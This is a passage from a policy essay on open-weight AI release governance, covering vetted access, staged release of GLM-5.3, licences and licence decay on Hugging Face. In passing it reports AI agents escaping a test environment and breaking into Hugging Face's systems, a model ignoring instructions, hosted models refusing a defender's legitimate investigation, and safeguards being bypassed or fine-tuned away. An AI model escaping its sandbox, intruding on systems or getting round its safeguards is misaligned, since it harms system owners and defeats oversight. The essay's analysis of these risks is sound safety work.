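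Legitimate applicants also have trouble with the strict schemes. OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it, and Daybreak is not available in every region. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. This is fairer to people who sent the wrong document, but it also gives dishonest applicants more attempts.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai, a Chinese developer, planned to give vetted security partners about two weeks to test its open-weight model GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. Such vetting controls only who gets the model early.

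### Two proposals for vetted downloads

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argue that some future models will be too dangerous to publish openly, at least at first. They suggest giving the weights of these models to selected outside developers, researchers and auditors through a gated download. The model's developer would have to vet each recipient and record details such as the proposed use, past activities and source of funding. Where feasible, it would also put a unique fingerprint in each copy. Researchers would get the weights only if their work needed them, which would exclude many. Someone testing how a model answers questions can often do so through a programming interface, while someone studying its internal workings needs nearly full access.

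Seger and colleagues make this proposal even though they expect leaks to be frequent. Weights usually fit in files of under 256 gigabytes, which people can pass on without being traced, and they cite the LLaMA leak as an example. They therefore suggest vetting recipients carefully and keeping their number low. That seems right, but a scheme with so few recipients can replace only a small part of what open release provides.

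Seger and colleagues are more worried about who chooses the recipients. A developer with too many requests to handle may favour people it already knows. It also has a commercial reason to prefer researchers who will support its interests, and may pass over those likely to find something embarrassing. The permissions it grants may also determine which questions approved academics can study. Seger and colleagues suggest that a body representing several interests should decide on access, and name the UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce as a candidate. This would reduce favouritism by the developer, but the body would need its own staff and would have just as many requests to handle.

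*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) makes a similar proposal for a narrower set of models. Most models would stay openly available, but if a frontier model exceeded a defined safety threshold and had clear scientific value, its developer would offer downloads only to credentialed researchers. The precedents are dbGaP, a US archive of genetic and health data, and UK Biobank, which both hold approved users to security standards. Other researchers could run experiments on the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights.

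The paper accepts that somebody would have to pay for continuing investment, monitoring and infrastructure, and says that developers committed to openness should be prepared to do so. A company that gives its model away may find that hard to justify, especially if a rival publishes without any checks. The paper also says that if models eventually become too capable for any safe level of openness, leaving most of the world without access may be the safest course, particularly if governments and technical experts agree.

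Much depends on the threshold, which Özcan and colleagues leave to others to define. They want government AI safety institutes to take the lead, but the institutes have different priorities and no common standard yet, so each developer uses its own judgement for now. Özcan and colleagues point out that Anthropic had warned that its hosted model Claude Opus 4 might carry high risks of helping with weapons of mass destruction. By July 2025, DeepSeek's open-weight R1 was scoring higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. This does not prove that R1 was equally dangerous, because general ability is not the same as the ability to help build a weapon. But gating one model achieves little if people can download a comparable one without a check.

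### How screening works at different scales

Even a good check produces very different results depending on who applies. The figures here are illustrative, not estimates for any real scheme.

Suppose 100,000 people apply to download a general-purpose model, and 10 of them are malicious. A screening check that stops 90% of malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 2% of legitimate ones would stop nine of the 10 and admit one. It would also reject about 2,000 legitimate applicants, or about 222 for every malicious one it stops.

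Now suppose that a specialist biological model attracts 200 applicants, of whom 2 are malicious. Few people would ask for such a model out of curiosity, so the malicious share could plausibly be higher. With the same error rates, the results are:

| | General-purpose model | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100,000 | 200 |
| Malicious applicants | 10 | 2 |
| Malicious applicants admitted, on average | 1 | 0.2 |
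| Chance that at least one gets in | 65% | 19% |
| Legitimate applicants rejected | about 2,000 | about 4 |
| Legitimate rejections per malicious applicant stopped | about 222 | about 2 |
| Staff time at 15 minutes per application | 25,000 hours | 50 hours |

The last two rows improve for different reasons. The number of honest people rejected for each malicious one depends on the share of applicants who are malicious, which rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. If that share had stayed the same, the smaller model would still have had about 222 honest people rejected for each malicious one. Staff time depends on the number of applicants. Reviewers with only 200 applicants could telephone each one's laboratory and hear every appeal, which might lower both error rates, but a developer with 100,000 would probably have to automate most decisions.

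The chances of admission are calculated on the assumption that everyone applies once and that the check succeeds or fails independently for each person. If a malicious applicant can try five times, with an independent 10% chance of success each time, their chance of getting in rises to 41%. The actual chance could be lower if a reviewer recognises them, or higher if they learn from each rejection what to change.

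The harm from a wrongful rejection also depends on what the gate restricts. People whom Anthropic's programme wrongly refuses can still use the company's generally available models, so they lose only part of what they wanted.

The general-purpose model's weights are also almost certain to leak if even one in 10,000 of its roughly 98,000 approved users leaks them. The nine malicious applicants the developer stopped could then download the model anyway, and the 2,000 honest people it rejected would have to use an unauthorised copy or go without. At the same leak rate, the specialist model's 194 approved users create a risk of about 2%, so its developer has a reasonable chance of keeping the weights among the people it chose.

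## Releasing in stages before the weights are public

In a staged release, the developer opens access to a model in steps and releases the weights last, or only to some users. Staff might test the model first, followed by a few invited organisations and then paying customers, all on the developer's servers. Until the last step, the developer can read logs, close accounts and swap in a corrected version. If early users find a serious problem, the developer can postpone or cancel publication.

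Casper and colleagues recommend releasing open models in stages so that developers can watch for unexpected uses and revise their safeguards and release plans. This works only if early use is similar enough to later use to be informative, and if the developer is prepared to act on what it learns.

An early example of this approach is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news and spam, so it first published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights. It released larger versions in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, in November, after reporting that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI could stop between releases but could not undo one, because the weights were already public. It also had to judge each larger model partly from how people had used a smaller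 one. By August, two recent computer science graduates had published their own version of the largest model, so OpenAI had less to gain from waiting longer.

Few developers of open models seem to have followed this example. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documents that developers had published for 16 open models and found no mention of staged deployment. Some of those developers may have run hosted previews without describing them as a safety measure, but the review suggests that they did not normally mention staging when they explained a release.

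### What Z.ai did with GLM-5.3

On Friday 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and held back the weights for about two weeks. The model's skill at attacking software had grown "faster than we expected", according to the company's model card, *GLM-5.3*. The card compares it with its predecessor, GLM-5.2:

| Benchmark | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding known vulnerabilities | 77.2% | 84.5% |
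| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | Attack-building tasks completed, out of 869 | 39 | 130 |
| ExploitBench | Progress towards a working attack | 24.4% | 54.4% |

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model became better at exploiting them as well, and by more than the company had planned.

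Z.ai called its plan "a staged approach to release" in a post quoted by traeai. Selected security partners would first evaluate the model in controlled settings. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that the company also planned to restrict the most sensitive security functions to verified users under a "trusted access" programme.

It is less clear who else could use the model in those two weeks. Baptista and Chen say that access initially went to a select group of launch partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, published when the weights had not yet been released, lists subscriptions from $18 a month and a programming interface with public prices. If ordinary customers already had hosted access, Z.ai could have learned from a much broader group than its partners.

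Before Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, researchers from two Chinese universities and several security firms used the model to look for flaws in real software. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that they found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 projects. This is good evidence that the model can help defenders, but it does not show how well its safeguards withstand an attack.

Z.ai gives much less detail about the delay itself. When it published the weights, the company said it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's advanced cyber capabilities, according to 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The model card describes its benchmark methods in detail, including which websites the model could reach during a test, but it gives no results from the safety evaluation, such as how often the model refuses harmful requests or what it can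 do after somebody fine-tunes the refusals away. OpenAI had published results of the second kind for gpt-oss a year earlier.

Z.ai had added safeguards that reject malicious requests while still supporting legitimate defensive testing, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). But eWeek published the article on 18 August, too early to cover the results of the full two weeks of testing. The model card lists no changes made during the delay. Its cyber scores match those Z.ai gave at launch, so there is no sign that the company weakened the model's attack skills before releasing the weights, although it may have reused the old figures.

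Better refusals would help mainly on hosted services. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) pointed out when it assessed GLM-5.2 that people who run the weights themselves can get round refusals. The trusted access programme has the same limit, because anyone who downloads the published weights also gets the model's skills unless Z.ai removed them before release. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modify or use the model once the weights were public.

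Alongside its benchmark scores, Z.ai opened a public ledger of the vulnerabilities its models had found. It also offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects' code for their maintainers. Defenders could use both immediately. Outsiders had much less information for judging whether the release was safe, because they had the capability scores but not the safety results.

Z.ai announced the weights on 28 August, but noze's *GLM-5.3* dates the release to 25 August, when Z.ai created the Hugging Face repository. The repository's stored record, also titled *GLM-5.3*, confirms that the download is not gated. The record dates from 4 September or later and shows 442,064 downloads, up from the 94,403 that noze counted on 2 September.

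Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence. For GLM-5.3, it wrote its own licence, which noze describes as almost identical to MIT apart from one clause. The clause applies to companies that sell access to the model, or fine-tuning of it, as a service. If such a company and its affiliates have had revenue above $10 billion in any 12 consecutive months, it must pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially. The clause exempts finished products with the model built in, and services that only pass requests on to another host.

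Brand and Lambert (2026) point out in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* that the English text does not define "affiliates", so some companies may not know whether the clause covers them. The clause also seems poorly targeted as a safety measure, because it imposes a check on the largest hosts, which can log requests and close accounts, but not on people who run the weights privately. The review may matter more to Z.ai for commercial reasons, since those hosts are also its strongest potential competitors in serving the model.

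Z.ai released a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, without the same kind of delay. It first offered the model free on other companies' services under the name Ox Alpha, without revealing who had made it, and then published the weights under the MIT licence. Brand and Lambert see the secrecy as a way to build excitement. But people still used the hosted model before its weights were public, so a developer could also learn something about safety from a preview it runs for marketing.

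### Whether two weeks could show anything

Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying open weights. Traeai quoted the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who was impressed by the model and saw it as another step towards the "inevitable proliferation" of strong cyber capabilities.

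OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more alarmed. In a 17 August post that linked to the launch page, he warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI competes with Z.ai, and weeks earlier its own agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Axios reports that Hugging Face investigated that breach with GLM-5.2, because the safeguards on leading US models had led them to refuse. An open model had therefore already helped a defender when hosted ones would not. This does not make Brockman's warning wrong, since it concerns what strangers will do with the weights, which the two-week delay was least able to reveal.

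Two weeks is long enough to run benchmarks, try known jailbreaks, fine-tune the model on harmful examples and test what it can do afterwards. A developer could reasonably cancel a release based on the results. But the way vetted security firms use the model is a poor guide to how later users will, because Z.ai chose firms that were unlikely to misuse it. The firms also work in controlled settings, whereas later users can remove the refusals, connect the model to their own tools and run it for months.

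Rare problems are hard to catch in a small group, even if its members resemble later users. Suppose a fraction *q* of users would encounter a certain fault within two weeks. If *n* early users act independently, the chance that at least one encounters it is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, the same formula as for leaks. The figures below are illustrative.

| Share of users who meet the fault | Chance of seeing it with 50 early users | Chance with 5,000 early users |
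|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 39% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 39% |

The developer would need about 30,000 early users to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one user in 10,000. If 100,000 people later ran the model, that fault would affect about ten of them. So it matters whether Z.ai's paying customers had access during the delay. Even if they did, someone at Z.ai would have had to recognise the fault in the logs, which is difficult when an attacker's request looks like a defender's.

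Independent testers took longer than two weeks to publish their findings. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, reported on 29 September that simple techniques bypassed the released model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. A month later, the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that the model's ability to write attack code had more than doubled since GLM-5.2 (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*,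 2026).

The weights had been public for two months by the time of Irregular's report. The testers might have worked faster with early access, and even a short stage of early access should catch a bypass this simple. Z.ai may well have known about the bypass and decided that it did not matter much because users can remove the safeguards anyway. That would be defensible, but Z.ai would then have to justify publishing the weights based on what the model can do without safeguards.

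A delay can also give defenders time to fix software before attackers get the model. Two weeks is short for this, since security researchers commonly allow software makers 90 days to repair a reported flaw, and Z.ai's ledger listed more than 2,000 flaws. However, closed models had already given defenders some warning, and those with access to the best ones had a head start much longer than two weeks. Barry's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models.

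The evidence since the release is inconclusive. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that by 6 October Lambert knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3. This is mildly reassuring and counts against predictions of immediate disaster. But attackers seldom announce which model they used, and Z.ai cannot see what people do with downloaded copies. An attack might also take longer than six weeks to prepare and discover.

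The biggest weakness in Z.ai's plan may have been that the company announced roughly when it would publish before the evaluation was finished. Reports of the announcement mention no result that would have made it stop. Outsiders would have learned more from such a condition, published in advance, than they did from the length of the delay.

### Green, yellow and red zones

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published a scheme that could supply conditions of this kind. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, deal only with open-weight models whose risky capabilities approach or match the frontier. They use "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings, which they take from a broader framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab. The lines separate three zones:

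- **Green:** the model has crossed neither line. The developer can release it with routine precautions and continue to monitor the risk.
- **Yellow:** the model has crossed a yellow line but not a red one. The developer needs stronger safeguards and should keep deployment under control.
- **Red:** the model has crossed a red line. The developer should suspend deployment and, if necessary, development.

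The yellow zone is awkward for open weights because a company can keep a hosted model under controlled deployment for years, but loses that control when it publishes the weights. For an open-weight developer, a yellow result therefore seems to mean hosted or vetted access until there is good evidence that the risk has fallen. In August, Z.ai in effect treated GLM-5.3 as yellow for two weeks and as green afterwards, without publishing the evidence for the change.

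Tse and colleagues argue that open-weight developers should set more cautious triggers in their pre-release tests because they can't use access restrictions to reduce some of the risk, as developers of closed models can. They base the degree of extra caution on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society could cope. The same test score could therefore justify releasing one model and withholding another. This approach is sensible, but it relies heavily on judgement, initially the developer's.

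One of their judgements already looks doubtful. They expect the risk from the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers, because such models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune. GLM-5.3's size, 753 billion weights, supports this. But noze found that one set of compressed versions had been downloaded 74,544 times by 2 September, within days of the release, and that compression was bringing the model within reach of an ordinary laboratory's hardware.

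Three of the eight contributors work for Z.ai, so a developer helped write the rules for judging its own releases. Z.ai knows what a developer can test and is more likely to follow rules it has accepted, but it also has an obvious interest in drawing lines that its next model will not cross. Wagner, who had praised the August delay as a first, works for the other co-author, Concordia AI, and gave feedback on the framework. The scheme would be more convincing if an outside body decided which zone a model belonged in.

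### Giving users part of a model

Between hosted access and published weights, a developer can try to let users run some or all of a model on their own machines without giving them a file they can copy and use freely. The three main ways to do this all have serious limits.

The first is to split the model. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. The developer gives the user the first and last layers and keeps the middle ones on its server. The user's machine converts the text into numbers, runs the first layers and sends the result to the server. The server runs the middle layers and sends its output back, and the user's machine runs the last layers. The downloaded layers are useless without the server, so the developer can still cut off a user's access.

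Splitting the model between the user and the server slows it down, because each new token depends on the one before it and needs its own trip to the server. If a round trip takes 50 milliseconds, the user gets at most 20 tokens a second, unless the software can process several at once. By comparison, Z.ai's hosted GLM-5.3 produces about 90 tokens a second. The user also needs a constant connection. The developer receives lists of numbers instead of text, which makes monitoring harder, but the developer may be able to reconstruct much of the text, which would undo the privacy benefit. A determined user can record what goes to the server and what comes back, then train replacements for the missing layers. Keeping more layers on the server makes this harder, but also makes the arrangement more like ordinary hosted access.

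The second way is to lock the model to particular hardware. The developer encrypts the weights and releases the key only to a processor whose identity it can verify using a secret built into the chip. The processor decrypts the weights inside a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read. This could have suited Z.ai's security partners, who might not want to send details of unrepaired flaws to another company's servers. They could have kept their prompts private while Z.ai limited the number of working copies and made the keys expire. Users also cannot easily fine-tune the refusals away, because they cannot access the weights.

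Hardware locks do not stop people from asking harmful questions or finding jailbreaks, and the developer learns nothing about either unless the system reports back. They also exclude anyone without a suitable processor. The greatest danger is that the attacker owns the machine. Researchers with physical access have extracted secrets from protected chips before, and an attacker would need to succeed only once to share the decrypted weights as an ordinary file.

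The third way is to compute on encrypted data. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and the result is encrypted too. Usually, the user encrypts a prompt, the server runs the model on it, and only the user can decrypt the answer. The weights stay on the server and the prompt stays private, but the developer can't monitor what users ask for, which was the point of a hosted stage. The developer could still count requests and close accounts.

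Alternatively, the developer can encrypt the weights and give them to the user. The user's machine does the calculation, but the answer can't be read without the developer's key. The developer can therefore refuse to decrypt answers for a blocked user, though in the simplest version it also sees every answer it decrypts. Both arrangements require far more computation than running the model normally, which makes them impractical for everyday use with a model that has hundreds of billions of weights. A developer that wants to learn from early users still has to rely mainly on its own servers.

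## Guidance and use terms for downstream users

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can still tell downstream users (anyone who adapts, hosts, builds on or runs the model) what the model is for, what can go wrong with it and what they must not do with it. Developers do this through model cards, acceptable use policies and licences, which often appear on the same web page but serve different purposes.

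A model card describes the model's purpose, performance, limits and risks, and some developers add a longer guide to responsible use. In its card for gpt-oss, for example, OpenAI warns companies that they may need to add their own safeguards to match the protections on its hosted services. A company can ignore this advice without breaking an agreement, though its product may be worse.

An acceptable use policy sets norms by listing forbidden uses. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these policies. Like the others, Meta's policy for Llama 4 forbids deception and illegal uses. It also requires people to disclose the known dangers of an AI system they build with the model.

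A licence gives people permission to use, change and share the model, and can attach conditions that are meant to be legally binding. GLM-5.3's licence, for instance, requires the largest hosting companies to pass a security review before they use the model commercially. A developer can also write its use policy into the licence, as Meta does, so that a user who breaks the policy loses permission to use the model.

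### What popular models tell their users

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They searched the model cards for safety-related words, using risk categories from the US standards body NIST, and recorded licences and use policies.

| What the model had | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | 498 | 99.6% |
| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
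| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| Permissive open-source licence | 307 | 61.4% |
| Acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The figure for safety fields may be too high because the word search was broad. The list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers includes any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that mentions a model's coding capabilities would count. The 256 models that Chae and colleagues place in this category are therefore weak evidence of how many developers warned about weapons.

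The figure for use policies leaves out Alibaba's policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, because neither their cards nor their licences mention it. Counting Qwen would raise the share of the sample with a policy to about 40%. The lower figure seems the better guide to what users are told, since anyone who downloads a Qwen model from Hugging Face would have to look for the policy.

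Model cards that do discuss safety often give readers little to act on. For example, developers warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining what they tested or what makes the safeguards fail. They also rarely disclose in a standard way whether they trained a model on another model's outputs, which can pass on that model's biases and refusal habits. Meta and Google used much more safety vocabulary than Qwen. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in safety vocabulary, so popularity does not seem to push developers to write better cards.

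Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card. Developers would name the models that influenced theirs, describe their safety training, and report how the model responds to role-play or gradual escalation. They would also state how much effort it takes to remove the safeguards, which is probably the most useful item for open weights. According to the card, anyone who fine-tunes the model should test its safety again, even after a seemingly minor change, and explain which parts of the original card still apply.

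Disclosure has a poor record in consumer law, where people seldom read long notices, and developers have a reason to overstate how good their models are. Chae and colleagues reply that readers of model cards have more technical skill than ordinary consumers, and that outside audits could check developers' claims. Their reply is reasonable for a company choosing a model for its product, but a hobbyist who compresses a model is unlikely to answer the several pages of questions on the proposed card.

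According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice encourages developers of open models to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. But the AI Act exempts many models under free and open-source licences from the duty to provide documentation to companies that build on them, unless the models pose a systemic risk.

### Who does what after release

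A developer cannot do all this work alone. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, held a workshop on the subject with GitHub in April 2024. The non-profit's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* divides 15 tasks among the developer, adapters who modify the model, hosts that store or run it, and builders who put it into applications.

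| Task | Developer | Adapter | Host | Application builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen training data | Leads | Supports | | |
| Test for safety and misuse | Leads | Supports | | Supports |
| Label AI-generated content | Leads | | | Leads |
| Provide guidance and safety tools | Leads | Supports | | |
| Publish a licence with use restrictions | Leads | | | |
| Moderate hosted models | | | Leads | |
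| Add safeguards for a particular use | | Leads | | Leads |
| Release in stages | Leads | | | |
| Build durable safeguards into the model | Leads | Supports | | |
| Add signatures or fingerprints | Leads | | | |
| Monitor misuse and feedback | Leads | Supports | Supports | Leads |
| Set up incident reporting | Leads | Supports | Leads | Leads |
| Enforce policies | | | Leads | Leads |
| Plan for withdrawal and incidents | Leads | Supports | Leads | |
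| Publish transparency reports | Leads | | Leads | Leads |

Several parties can help prevent sexual images made without the subject's consent. The developer can screen such images out of the training data, and adapters can add filters. A host can remove models tailored to produce them, and an application builder can detect attempts and let users report them. One party can sometimes catch what another missed, but each also has an excuse to assume that somebody else is dealing with the problem. Partnership on AI warns that nobody may end up taking responsibility.

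The developer writes the licence, but hosts and application builders enforce policies because they can close users' accounts. A host can remove a model that breaks the host's rules, but usually only the rights holder or its agent can enforce the licence in court. Hosts also have more power over uploaders than over downloaders, since uploaders need an account and could lose what they have on the site.

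Adapters lead on only one task. That looks too light, given how much information disappears when people adapt models.

### Why a use policy may bind nobody

Suppose a developer releases a model under the Apache 2.0 licence and posts a policy on its website that bans surveillance. A company downloads the model and uses it to track protesters. If the developer sued, the company could reply that the licence had already given it permission. Apache 2.0 grants everyone broad rights to use, modify and share the work. It sets conditions for passing copies on, such as keeping the required notices, but none restricts how people use the model. Chae and colleagues conclude that a separate policy therefore cannot take that permission back. The MIT licence raises the same problem.

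The company could also reply that it never agreed to the policy. Users can rely on a permissive licence without accepting anything, but a ban on certain uses generally needs their agreement. US courts have been sceptical of "browsewrap" terms, which a website links to and treats visitors as having accepted. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a federal appeals court refused to hold a customer to such terms because the website had not given adequate notice of them.

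A click-through gate like the one on Apertus 1.5 makes it much harder for a user to argue that they never accepted the policy, because the developer can show that they did. But the user can still point to the permission in the licence, so the developer would have to persuade a court that the click created a separate agreement limiting that permission. Apache 2.0 also lets the user pass the model to others, who may never see the gate.

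Putting the restrictions in the licence avoids the contradiction. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) made the case for this when AI ethics guidelines were multiplying. It argued that guidelines can help set norms but are hard to enforce, whereas the owner of a licensed model could sue for breach of contract or intellectual property infringement. The owner would have to detect the violation, which is especially difficult with open weights, and be willing to go to court.

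In the 500-model study, 17.8% of models had a custom licence that included a use policy. Chae and colleagues have drafted an AI-model version of Apache 2.0 that includes a use policy, although a licence that restricts uses does not meet the usual definition of open source.

Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that model weights are largely not copyrightable, which may be a basic weakness of custom licences. Copyright protects human authorship, but weights are numbers produced by an automated training process, and a computer uses them to carry out a function. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, people may not need a licence to copy them.

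The developer could instead rely on contract law. But US federal copyright law sometimes overrides state-law claims that would give a company copyright-like control over material that copyright doesn't protect. Whether a court would enforce a restriction may depend on where the case is heard, what the restriction covers and whether the defendant agreed to it, since someone who receives the weights from a friend has made no agreement with the developer.

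Developers have done little to settle these questions. As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sought damages or a court order over its terms of use, and the only enforcement they found was the suspension of some accounts. Companies still present the terms to governments as safeguards. When a US agency asked in 2024 how open models might affect rights and safety, Meta cited its responsible-use guides and the Llama 2 policy. The agency had reason to treat that answer cautiously, because no court had tested whether the policy could work as a safeguard.

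### How restrictions disappear as people adapt models

Even an enforceable restriction does little good if later users cannot find it. Fine-tuning preserves many of a model's abilities because they are in the weights, but the licence is in separate files and labels, so anyone who adapts the model has to state it again. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often people pass on the licence information.

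Researchers collected the details of 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025. To trace which models came from which, they started with the labels uploaders use to name a base model. They then searched the model cards for links and phrases such as "fine-tuned from", and looked for name endings that indicate a compressed copy. They ignored tables comparing a model's scores with those of others, and discarded references they could not match to a repository. The resulting family tree had 1,033,781 links.

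Xu and colleagues checked the method against GPT-5's reading of 417 repositories. About 94% of the links the method found were correct, and it found about 94% of the links that GPT-5 identified. It was less reliable for models with no parent, wrongly assigning a parent to about three in ten of them.

A second program identified licences that restricted harmful uses. It checked the repository's own licence file or, if there was none, the standard text of any licence the uploader had named. Phrases such as "must not" raised a licence's score when they appeared near words such as "surveillance" or "malware". References to an acceptable use policy or a known responsible-use licence also raised the score. The researchers tested the program on 200 licence texts that a person and a language model had labelled. Of the licences it flagged, 96% did restrict harmful uses, and it flagged 91% of all the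 licences that did.

Xu and colleagues then looked for models that had such restrictions and no parent model. They found 1,916, which together had 133,812 descendants within ten steps. Each step is one adaptation, such as fine-tuning or compression, so a compressed version of a fine-tuned model is two steps from the original.

The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps. The fitted curve for the share left after *h* steps is

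0.5^(*h*/1.31)

This gives about 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. The curve fits the data closely.

Xu and colleagues also measured whether an outsider could work out from public information which restrictions applied. They called a model auditable if it and all its ancestors had recognisable licences and any licence conflicts from merging models had been resolved. This can give a different answer from the first measure. If someone relabels a restricted model as MIT, the new version no longer shows the restriction, but an auditor with complete records can see what happened. A model may also repeat the original restriction but not be auditable because one of its ancestors has no licence.

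| Steps from the original | Restriction still visible (fitted curve) | Auditable (measured) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 38% |
| 6 | 4% | 26% |
| 7 | 2% | 9% |

After the drop to 38%, the auditable share rises above half at some points between the second and fourth steps before falling again. Xu and colleagues place a "governance horizon" at the seventh step, the first at which no more than 20% of models are auditable. The 20% threshold makes the problem sound more distant than it is. A 40% threshold would put the horizon at the first step, and most derivatives are only a few steps from an original.

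Most of the loss seems to come from people leaving the licence out. The researchers looked for deliberate relabelling among merged models with at least one restricted parent and found little. When all the parents with known terms were restricted, 4.5% of the merged models had a permissive licence, and when those parents had conflicting terms, 6.6% did. Someone adapting a model may have forgotten to fill in the licence field, which is easier to fix than deliberate relabelling.

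These results describe the licence information people can see, and a legal obligation may survive after the label disappears. The audit also gives an abandoned experiment the same weight as a model with millions of downloads. Licence information is probably more complete for popular models, since 85% of the top 500 had an explicit licence. The audit excluded repositories with restricted access, which may have removed some gated originals and made their family trees start at a copy.

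Xu and colleagues compared the models with packages on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. They started with packages under strict licences such as the GPL, which requires people who distribute modified versions to keep the same terms. They scored the licences of packages that depended on these from 0 (permissive) to 1 (strict). The average fell from 1 to 0.53 after one dependency step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between about 0.30 and 0.42 through the fifth. It rose at the sixth, but only 80 packages were at that step.

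They attribute the difference to software packages listing their dependencies in machine-readable form, so nobody has to describe the connection again. This is plausible, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. The first step was about as damaging on PyPI as on Hugging Face. The researchers also excluded packages whose licence they could not identify, although missing licences were the main cause of failure among the models. And the PyPI score measures how strict a licence is, rather than whether anyone can tell which terms apply.

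One remedy would be for a platform to copy a parent's licence to any derivative that lacks one. In simulations, this did almost nothing when the platform applied it to half of the models with missing information. Many of them had no ancestor with a known licence, so there was nothing to copy. Making uploaders declare a licence worked better. The simulated rule treated a model as restricted if there was nothing to inherit, and had these effects:

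| Share of missing licences covered by the rule | Average horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 7 steps |
| 25% | 7.3 steps |
| 50% | 8.5 steps |
| 75% | 19.8 steps |
| 100% | More than 30 steps |

At 75%, results vary widely around the average, from 8 steps to more than 30, depending on which models the rule happened to cover. Part of the improvement is also artificial, because a default label makes a model count as auditable even if nobody knows what its maker intended. Default labels would also wrongly mark some permissive models as restricted.

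Still, requiring a declaration at upload seems worthwhile. It would take most uploaders a few seconds and would help most in the first few steps of a chain, where most models are. For longer chains, Xu and colleagues want platforms to keep their own register of which models came from which, or developers to attach cryptographically signed records. These tools are at an early stage, and a register would miss models people share elsewhere.

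### The Chinese military and Llama

Meta's experience with Llama shows what can happen when a developer does learn of a violation. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters report published on 1 November 2024, described a paper by six Chinese researchers, some of whom worked for institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers had fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion weights on 100,000 military dialogue records to create ChatBIT, a tool for analysing intelligence and answering military questions. They hoped to extend it to strategic planning and command decisions.

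Llama's terms prohibited uses including "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Molly Montgomery, a Meta policy director, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". According to PhoneArena's *Meta is letting the US military access its AI models*, the company also argued that an outdated version of Llama mattered little beside China's own investment in AI. Meta may well be right about the harm, but its terms would still be hard to enforce. It could declare that the researchers had lost their permission, but their copy would keep working, and a lawsuit against a Chinese military institute would be unlikely to stop them.

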